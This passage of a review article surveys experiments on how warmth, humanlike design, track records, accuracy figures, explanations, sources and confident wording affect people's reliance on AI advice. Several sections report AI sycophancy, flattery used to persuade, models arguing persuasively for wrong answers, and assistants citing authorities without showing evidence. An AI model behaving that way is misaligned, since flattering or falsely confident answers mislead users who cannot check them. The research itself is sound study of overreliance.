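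In a follow-up with 604 people, Chen and colleagues measured how much people relied on an AI's answers. Participants watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People agreed with Theta about 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

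An exploratory analysis suggests why the companion video made so little difference. People who credited language models with more cognitive capacity agreed with Theta more often, which resembles Colombatto and colleagues' result for intelligence. Emotional capacity had no detectable link with agreement. The link with cognitive capacity was weak: even if it were wholly causal, raising cognitive ratings by half a point would lift agreement only from 75% to about 77%, less than the margin of error of around five points for each group.

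The machine video specifically reduced agreement with Theta's self-contradictory answers, to 57% compared with roughly 64% in the other groups. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking of AI as a machine keeps people alert. That may well be true, but contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones in this experiment, so rejecting them did not help people find the truth. Contradictions are presumably a better sign of error in ordinary use.

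Degachi and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot persona with a scientific one in a simulated health search about coffee and the heart. The friendly persona used jokes, emojis and everyday language, while the scientific one used statistics and technical terms. One of the chatbot's three replies contained an error, which participants could find by opening the linked sources. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they agreed with the chatbot, how accurate they were or how much they trusted it.

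With only 57 participants, this is weak evidence. Each person saw just one wrong reply, so the margin of error for comparing overreliance between the groups could be as large as 26 percentage points. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the personas differed in more than friendliness. In a separate check, people mostly described the scientific persona as a health expert. If warmth and apparent expertise both increase reliance, their effects could cancel out in this comparison.

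The paper reports that people checked source pages more often with the friendly persona, but this finding is shaky because a few frequent clickers could have produced it. Two-thirds of participants never clicked a link, and four opened source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical model assumes that the variance of such counts is about equal to their average after accounting for the other factors, but the overall variance was about 16 times the average. The model also estimated 18 coefficients from only 57 people.

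Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used a standard adviser experiment in which some of the advice was wrong. Participants in Japan made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. Three AI advisers then gave their views. For 88 participants, the advisers had photographs of human faces, names and a conversational tone. The researchers compared them with 89 people from an earlier study who had seen plain advisers:

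| Task | Switch rate: plain | Switch rate: humanlike | Wrong advice rejected: plain | Wrong advice rejected: humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% | 38% | 43% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% | 68% | 74% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% | 58% | 56% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Averaged over the three tasks, the switch rate was about two points higher with the humanlike advisers (margin of error around seven points). Because the humanlike group joined later, the comparison isn't properly randomised, and other differences between the groups could have hidden a real effect or created the appearance of one.

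Agreement among the plain advisers mattered much more. On the income task, participants switched to the majority view in 84% of disagreements when all three advisers were unanimous, and in 44% when they were split. People who thought the advisers were more intelligent than themselves also switched more often on the reoffending task, but there was no detectable difference on the other two tasks.

### Why the results differ

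The simplest explanation for these experiments' differing results is that warmth has a small effect, which most of them could not detect. An increase of five percentage points in agreement would fit both the wide interval in Yazan and colleagues' experiment and the margins of error in the experiments on flood barriers, coffee and panels of advisers. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, so the true figure is probably well below the 17 points that Yazan and colleagues' central estimate implies for someone with an even chance of agreeing.

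The trust game result is harder to explain this way, because the study was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. The difference in what the studies measured probably matters more there. A person can find a chatbot's answer to a factual question a little more convincing without thinking the chatbot any more generous. People can also send more messages to a sociable chatbot, as they did in the same study, without trusting it more.

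The effect of warmth may also depend on the task. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict. Someone who searched for the answer could find support for more than one option, so a pleasant manner might have influenced which one they chose. In the drone experiments, people deferred to the advice mostly when they were unsure. Participants making the flood-barrier decision had nothing to look up and faced no consequences, so they may have had less doubt for warmth to resolve. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet varied both warmth and uncertainty in the same experiment.

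Whether the system is right or wrong seems less likely to explain why warmth had an effect in one experiment and not in others, since the estimates for right and wrong answers were so similar. Wrong answers still matter, because an experiment without them can't detect overreliance.

Most of the "neutral" chatbots were already fairly friendly. In both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated the neutral chatbots above the middle of the scale for warmth, and GPT-4o is sociable by default. The experiments therefore mostly show the effect of making a friendly chatbot friendlier. Removing the friendliness altogether could have a larger effect.

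Experimenters usually keep the facts the same and change only the tone. This isolates the effect of warmth on users but leaves out its effect on the system. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which training language models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that trains its assistant to be friendly may therefore make it more likely to tell users, wrongly, that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, particularly if they already think so. More people would then follow wrong advice even if the friendly tone itself had no influence on them.

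## What makes an AI system seem competent

In several of the experiments on ChatGPT, robots and personas, people followed a system more often when they thought it was intelligent or good at the task. But users can't observe competence directly. Someone who asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin doesn't know how often the system is right about drug interactions. They can see how confident the answer sounds, how long it is and whether it cites anything, and they may remember how earlier answers turned out.

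### When a sign of competence is worth following

A sign like this is informative only if right answers show it more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that an answer is right = odds before seeing the sign × (share of right answers with the sign ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. If it adds a detailed explanation to every answer, right or wrong, the mere presence of an explanation should not change the user's confidence. If it writes "I'm not sure" in 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, an answer has a 37% chance of being right when it includes those words and a 78% chance when it doesn't.

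Deferring to a system because it seems competent is reasonable only if that impression reflects how well the system performs. The competence explanation leaves open whether it does, since a system could seem competent because of a long run of correct answers or because of a tidy layout.

### A record of right answers

Past accuracy should be one of the best signs of competence, if users can find out what it was. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments with advisers that had been always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

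In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. The first four conversations established its track record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

The first experiment (123 students) gave feedback and the second (128 students) didn't. Both ended with a question that the participant was very unsure about. The third (420 students) assigned feedback at random and ended with the question on which the participant was most confidently right, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. In that experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint stating "the correct answer", with no reasons. The switch rates on the final question were:

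| Final question | Form of advice | Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant very unsure | Conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant very unsure | Conversation | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Participant very unsure | Conversation | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right | Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant sure and right | Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
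| Participant sure and right | Hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Participant sure and right | Hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a perfect record far more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The rates were 38% for the perfect adviser and 48% for the one that was always wrong, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

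Everyone who switched in the third experiment gave up a right answer, which makes the 67% less reassuring. Feedback reduced overreliance on the bad adviser from 48% to 21%, but increased it on the good one from 38% to 67%. Following the good adviser was still sensible, because participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence, while the adviser had just been right four times out of four. A sign of competence can therefore be worth following in general and still mislead people when a good system is wrong.

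Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it rather than gain it. The second experiment supports this, since people followed an adviser with no confirmed record about 90% of the time, but that left almost no room for an increase. When participants were sure of their own answer, feedback on a good adviser made them switch to its answer more often, by 29 percentage points (margin of error roughly 19). So people apparently can gain trust in a system, at least when they start with a reason to resist it.

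Some people still follow an adviser with a bad record. In the first experiment, participants who had just watched the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them followed it on the final question. They were only 21% confident in their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Even without feedback, people noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Participants often resisted particular false claims, but they were no more wary of the adviser afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Knowledge of the subject didn't obviously help. Participants who rated themselves more expert got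 more questions right at the start but were no harder to persuade.

### Conversations, hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, conversations changed 42% of final answers and hints changed 17%. A good record helped both, and the researchers' planned test found no difference in how much it helped. Because a hint is a line of text with no voice, face or persona, its benefit from a good record is easier to explain by perceived competence than by humanness.

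The advantage of conversation over hints is harder to interpret because conversation adds both arguments and social behaviour. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation. When the adviser flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers allowed for how the participant had opened. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation. Flattery also can't account for most of the persuasion. GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, won 83% of disagreements on the first question, although it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

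The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. The 263 people taking the advice got feedback, and nobody told them whether the adviser was human. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, they ended with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when the adviser was human. When they and the adviser disagreed on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%.

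People followed the model even though 94% of those who talked to it recognised it as an AI. Participants with a human adviser were split on whether the adviser was a person or an AI, and the two groups switched at similar rates on the final question (51% and 47%, with a margin of error of about 18 points on the difference).

The human advisers weren't experts, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, while the model used it in 59%. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the model. So the model probably seemed more competent in part because it argued better. An expert, such as a pharmacist, might do much better against it than these advisers.

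Better arguments are a weaker sign of accuracy when they are easy to make for false answers. On the final question, the humans persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for the model. This suggests that the model's persuasiveness was a weaker guide to the truth, though the difference between the 32-point and 15-point gaps wasn't statistically significant.

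When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, they found that true answers were more persuasive than false ones mainly among people who were already confident. For someone 50% confident in their first answer, the model was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 points more persuasive when it was right. The quality of an argument is therefore least useful as a guide for people who know little about the subject, who are presumably the most likely to ask for advice.

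These switch rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, because participants earned nothing for accuracy, most were students, and the adviser was instructed to persuade them. But participants were also told that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, a warning most chatbot users don't read before asking a question.

### Stated accuracy and reputation

Few people learn within minutes whether a chatbot's answer was correct, so a developer might publish an accuracy figure instead. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach tested such figures in large randomised experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected how often they changed their predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the observed accuracy. In *When Confidence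 Meets Accuracy* (2022), Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow a model more than its displayed confidence did, especially once people had watched it perform.

People don't always interpret accuracy figures sensibly. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants who were trying to detect deception trusted a model more if they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%. Higher figures increased trust further, so the number itself mattered, but participants also seem to have been impressed by seeing a statistic at all. When the researchers also explained the 50% figure in terms of frequencies, trust fell back to about its level with no figure.

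He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving how people relied on the system. One likely reason is that people can't tell from an average which answers are wrong. A system that answers 95% of medical questions correctly may do much worse on drug interactions, and even an accurate figure for drug interactions wouldn't show whether a particular answer about warfarin is wrong.

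There is less evidence about reputation. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI answers and found little research on chatbots that speak for a company, hospital or employer. They think a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge how far to trust an answer. They also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. An airline's reputation for running flights is weak evidence that its chatbot describes the company's rules accurately.

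In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, initial reliance was high before the adviser had any record, and much of it seems to have come from what the adviser wrote rather than from the reputation of AI. With feedback, hints from "an experimental AI assistant", a label that may have lowered reliance, started at a switch rate of only about 30%, while conversations started at between 61% and 74%.

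### Explanations and cited sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. In August 2024, they gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions along with answers from Theta, the fictitious AI that Chen and colleagues also used. Each participant saw eight answers, one for every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The share of final answers that agreed with Theta's was:

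| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Theta wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

Across answers with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement by an average of about 9 points when Theta was right and 7 points when it was wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made them agree more with both. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask more, as 71% said they would ask a follow-up question after a right answer alone, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

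In this experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write an explanation for both the right and the wrong answer to every question, so having an explanation didn't make an answer more likely to be right. The content of the explanations was sometimes a clue, because three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with explained wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so it was sensible to treat a contradiction as a warning. However, only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, and people may have resisted those wrong answers for other reasons.

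The sources helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none and 20% when Theta was wrong and gave no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, and even they usually accepted the wrong answer.

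Some participants also treated sources as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. That was a mistake in this experiment, because Theta was right equally often with and without them. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A system that cites invented or irrelevant pages could also gain credit for having sources, without helping users catch its errors.

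In their review, Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But making answers easier to check doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in answers to questions about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but the study found no significant difference in how much they relied on it. Several had little time to edit the answers, and an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect.

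Showing people how an AI reached its verdict can even mislead them about its accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photograph and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate accuracy, but people who saw it followed the advice more. Seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions.

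Outside the experiment, agreement between separate sources of evidence is often a good sign, so participants were probably applying a sensible rule where it didn't hold. They had no easy way to tell that it didn't.

### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. The researchers asked 301 US participants to each estimate the probability that 40 answers from a language model were right. They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

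Researchers measured how often a random right answer received a higher estimated chance of being correct than a random wrong answer. Guessing gives 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

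In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the answers and the confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even though length didn't indicate accuracy. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (57%).

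Wording had a strong effect. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and more confident again after "I am sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives reliance rates for exact phrases:

| Wording before the answer | Share who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
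| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean nothing, but the gap between 4% and 96% is certainly meaningful. With no other information, people took the stated confidence almost at face value.

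People would be right to trust confident wording if a system sounded confident only when it was likely to be correct. To estimate the effect of such a system, Steyvers and colleagues looked at only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This test is indirect, because nobody in the experiment used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

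It also didn't lead people to choose more right answers on the multiple-choice questions, where they could pick their own answer after reading the model's reply. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Someone who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which of the other three options is correct. Knowing this may be more useful to someone with a drug question, who can ring a pharmacist.

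The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are long out of date. Current systems make far fewer errors on such questions, so their confidence is better justified on average, but a rare wrong answer may still sound exactly like a right one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models' confidence still systematically fails to match reality, particularly when they act as agents that must decide whether to go ahead, check their work or ask for help.

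Later research partly supports hedging. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which some kinds of uncertainty wording improved reliance and others didn't. The benefit depends on hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because a system that hedged every answer would make people rely on it less whether it was right or wrong.

### General warnings

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is the simplest hedge, and it has the same flaw, because it appears beside every answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a warning didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. They found more promise in descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which improved how people relied on the system in three tasks in another experiment.

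In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models, some specific to health and some explaining how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health lowered it more. The cards didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI, but among those who knew more about AI, confidence was higher with the cards than with the disclaimer.

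People can feel confident about when to rely on AI without being good at judging it, and the study didn't measure whether anyone followed wrong advice. With lower trust, people might reject more errors, or they might reject good and bad answers alike.

### What users question in real conversations

Laboratory participants know someone is studying them, and the questions aren't their own. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked instead at 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, most of them with ChatGPT or similar chatbots. Each exchange consisted of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

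A language model sorted those replies into three groups: checking, when users asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"); challenging, when they disputed the answer or offered a correction; and accepting, when they simply carried on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers, and this was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These highly sceptical conversations made up 14% of those that opened with a technical problem, 12% of those that opened with a request for information, and 5% of those that opened with a writing task.

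The assistants often implied they had evidence without showing it. They referred to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.33% of answers contained a web address. After allowing for errors in the software that counted these references, Biswas and Lin estimated that answers referring to an authority outnumbered those with a web address by between 10 and 20 to one. Some links may also have disappeared when users exported their conversations. In the records from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, about 40% of answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source.

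Users questioned answers that referred to authority somewhat more often than other answers, so these references didn't obviously discourage questions. When the assistant expressed uncertainty, users were also 10% more likely to check the answer and 4% more likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. These differences aren't comparable with the much larger effects of hedging in experiments. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, which users might query anyway, and a hedge can lead someone to drop an answer without saying so.

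The transcripts also don't show whether the answers were right, so a 28.7% rate of questioning could be too low, too high or about right. They don't record clicks on links, searches elsewhere or what people did next. Someone who reads that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and then asks about the dose counts as accepting the answer, whether they go on to call a pharmacist or take the pill. When users did check an answer in the transcripts, they mostly asked the same assistant that gave it. The study also left out any answer that ended a conversation, because there was no reply to classify. If nearly all of the 98,007 conversations ended with an answer, the study omitted about one answer in six, and these may often have been the ones users acted on.

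## Experiments that vary humanness and competence together

Experiments that independently vary how human and how knowledgeable an assistant seems can rule out some of the ways the two might be connected. Transcripts can't show which of the two led people to accept an answer, and neither can most experiments, because they deliberately vary only one.

### Four possible connections

Suppose that some users put their drug questions to a talking face and others to a text box. In each group, some have seen the system answer earlier questions correctly, and others have seen it make mistakes. Humanness and competence could affect reliance in at least four ways:

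- separate effects: the face makes people more willing to follow advice, perhaps because refusing feels rude, and a good record does so because it is evidence of accuracy
- humanness as a sign of intelligence: the face makes the system seem cleverer, and people follow it for that reason
- intelligence as a sign of humanness: a system that answers well starts to seem like a person, but people follow it only because it answers well
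- different reactions to errors: the face matters little until the system makes a mistake, and then changes how quickly people stop following it

Each makes a different prediction:

| Connection | Effect of the face on switching | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | Similar with a good or a bad record | The face need not raise perceived intelligence |
| Humanness as a sign of intelligence | Largest when people know little about the record | The face raises perceived intelligence |
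| Intelligence as a sign of humanness | None | A good record raises perceived humanness |
| Different reactions to errors | Appears after mistakes | Trust falls faster or more slowly with the face |

Reani and colleagues found that perceived humanness correlated with trust, although the system's photograph, name and conversational style had no detectable effect on trust. This could be because intelligence makes a system seem more human and also makes people trust it more.

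People may make allowances for a humanlike system's errors, as they would for a colleague's. But INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes the opposite theory, that the more a system seems to think and act for itself, the more its failures feel like betrayal. People who expect to feel betrayed may trust it less from the start.

### An invented example

The switch rates in this table are invented:

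| | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Text box | 30% | 60% |
| Talking face | 42% | 64% |

The face raises the switch rate by 12 points when the record is bad and by 4 points when it is good. Its main effect is the average of the two, 8 points. A good record raises the rate by 30 points with the text box and 22 with the face, so its main effect is 26 points. The interaction is the difference between the face's two effects, 4 − 12 = −8 points.

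The main effect of the record is about three times that of the face. The two also interact, and the face matters most when the system is unreliable, which is when extra switching does the most harm.

This pattern counts against the face and the record having purely separate effects. People may forgive a system's mistakes more readily when it has a face, or they may find a bad record hard to interpret and use the face as a sign of intelligence. Adding two groups who know nothing about the record, one shown the face and one not, would help to decide between these explanations. If the face has its largest effect in these groups, people are probably using it in place of missing evidence. If its effect is largest after mistakes, forgiveness is more likely.

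Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. With 150 people in each of the four groups and one disagreement per person, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for a main effect and 15 for the interaction. The experiment could barely detect the face's average effect and would probably miss the interaction. Halving either margin would take four times as many people.

Main effects alone can also hide a real influence. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the experiment on flood barriers, warmth made the assistant less persuasive when it didn't tailor its arguments, but not when it did. The average effect of warmth was only −1.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero (−6.5 to 2.8).

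### Why adjusting for a perception can mislead

A researcher might vary only the system's face, not its competence, and try to remove the effect of perceived intelligence by comparing people who rated the system as equally intelligent. This comparison can make the face appear to have an effect of its own when it has none.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all users are technology enthusiasts, who switch to the advice 70% of the time, and that the others switch 30% of the time. Neither the face nor perceived intelligence affects whether anyone switches. The enthusiasts call the system intelligent whether it has a face or a text box, while the others call it intelligent only when it has a face.

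Both groups switch 50% of the time, so the experiment correctly shows that the face has no effect. But among people who called the system intelligent, those with the text box are all enthusiasts and switch 70% of the time, while those with the face are a mix of enthusiasts and others and switch 50% of the time. Comparing only these people makes the face seem to reduce switching by 20 percentage points.

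A standard mediation analysis would make a second error. The face raises the share of people who call the system intelligent from 50% to 100%. Among people with the text box, those who call it intelligent switch 40 points more often than those who don't. The analysis would therefore find:

effect through perceived intelligence = 0.5 × 40 = +20 points

direct effect = −20 points

The total of zero is correct, but both parts are wrong because people are no longer comparable once the researcher sorts them by a rating that the face influenced.

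### Advisers that get worse

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice started out reliable and gradually got worse. People's trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, and the effect was stronger when they were uncertain. The difference mostly disappeared when the advisers made humanlike attempts to repair trust.

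This is the clearest support for the idea that humanness changes how people react to errors. The paper calls the effect "trust resilience". It is useful when a normally reliable adviser makes a few mistakes, but continuing to follow an adviser that is no longer reliable is overreliance.

A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), however, found little evidence that trust in any of its advisers was resilient, although trust declined differently for different advisers. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, whose reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. If the words were evenly divided, each person saw only about six per adviser at each level of reliability, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

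*Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (2016), a brain-imaging study, offers weak evidence of betrayal. Its 24 advised participants accepted good advice more often than bad. There was no overall difference between human and machine advisers, but in the second half of the task participants used bad advice less when it came from the human. This result (p = 0.035) could easily be chance, because each adviser had only about 12 participants and it was one of seven effects tested. Together, these studies leave it uncertain whether humanness makes people more forgiving, less forgiving or neither.

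### Asking for advice and taking it

Kulms and Kopp's *The effect of embodiment and competence on trust and cooperation* describes a two-by-two experiment from 2016 in which 55 people played a puzzle game similar to Tetris with a computer partner. Some played with "Sam", a virtual person who blinked and breathed beside the board, while others had a partner with no body. The partner offered to suggest where to place a block nine times, and participants could ignore each offer, or look at the suggestion and then accept or reject it. The suggestions were either the best available move or the worst.

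People adopted an average of 4.44 of the nine suggestions when the suggestions were good and 0.85 when they were bad. They looked at and rejected an average of 0.85 good suggestions and 4.93 bad ones. So they adopted about 84% of the good suggestions they looked at and 15% of the bad ones. Good suggestions also raised the partner's ratings for competence (3.29 against 2.33 out of 5) and trustworthiness (3.35 against 2.60).

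Sam's body had a smaller effect, which came earlier. When Sam was on the screen, people asked to see their first suggestion sooner, at offer 1.21 on average rather than 1.81. They also ignored somewhat fewer offers, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The body seems to have made people more willing to hear advice, but there was no clear sign that it made them more willing to follow it.

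Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, compared a computer, a virtual agent and a human agent in a cooperative task. People gave the more humanlike partners higher trust ratings but were no more likely to adopt their advice; only the quality of the advice affected adoption.

These results are good evidence for the competence explanation in tasks where people can judge the advice themselves. In the 2016 game, a bad suggestion left visible gaps on the board. But someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin can't see a mistake in the answer, so a humanlike face could influence them more.

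Ratings don't always favour competence, either. *Brains or Beauty* (2017) varied how reliable and how attractive a virtual agent was, and attractiveness affected how trustworthy and accurate people thought the agent was at least as much as reliability did. If people think an attractive agent is more accurate, they are treating its looks as a sign of competence. But this result is about attractiveness rather than humanness, and it shows how people rated the agent, not whether they followed its advice.

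### Versions with chatbots

Experiments on language models have mostly varied humanness and competence separately. Yazan and colleagues came close to a crossed design by combining a warm or neutral chatbot with right and wrong answers. But participants didn't learn which answers were wrong, so the experiment varied the chatbot's accuracy more than its apparent competence. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied two aspects of humanlike design, but perceived competence stayed about the same.

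In one of the seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) changed apparent competence without changing humanness. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms, labelled only A and B, decide which of two noisy images contained a pattern. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but people still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident in its choices (58.9 against 55.1 out of 100), more competent and more trustworthy. A record can evidently create an impression of competence that lasts after the difference in accuracy is gone, even without a face, voice or persona. Nobody was asked to take the algorithms' advice in this experiment.

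Two planned studies would fill part of the gap. Talay, in *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?*, proposes a hiring task in which an assistant has either a humanlike avatar or a basic chat window, and either high or low accuracy. The study would measure, among other outcomes, whether people comply and how long they take to decide. Talay expects design and accuracy to affect behaviour through trust, so the results will be easier to interpret if the analysis compares all four groups in full before adjusting for trust ratings. Kummer and Bick (2025), in *Faces of AI*, plan to cross humanlike design with high and low stakes, using healthcare and retail. They expect humanlike features to help when stakes are low and to reduce trust when they are high, but they will measure only the intention to follow advice.

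Experiments that vary humanness and competence together will need larger differences between versions of the AI than most researchers have used so far. If the versions seem as alike as the financial advisers that Reani and colleagues tested, an experiment has little chance of detecting whether competence changes the effect of humanness.

### Human advisers as a hard test

Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5 influenced participants more than human advisers, who were other participants, did. If people followed advice mainly because its source seemed human, the human advisers should have had more influence. Two further experiments from 2026 also compare chatbots with human advisers, with money at stake.

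The first experiment comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers used no deception and said so. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

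People much preferred the AI, rating it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers by 0.9 to 1 standard deviations. They also found it more sycophantic. In the transcripts, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do, compared with 47% of the humans.

But none of the differences in donations was statistically significant. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The margin of error for the difference between AI and human advice was about £5, so a small effect remains possible.

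When the advisers suggested an amount, their suggestions were almost identical, at £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from people. Such similar advice would lead to similar donations whether people followed both advisers closely or neither, so the result doesn't show that people ignored the AI's advice despite admiring it. The study is good evidence that a large difference in stated trust need not change an outcome, but it offers little evidence about which adviser people follow more. A better test would compare how much people changed their donations when each adviser disagreed with them.

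When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, however, it adapted to the person it was advising, which left it little opportunity to change that person's mind.

### Choosing between two funds

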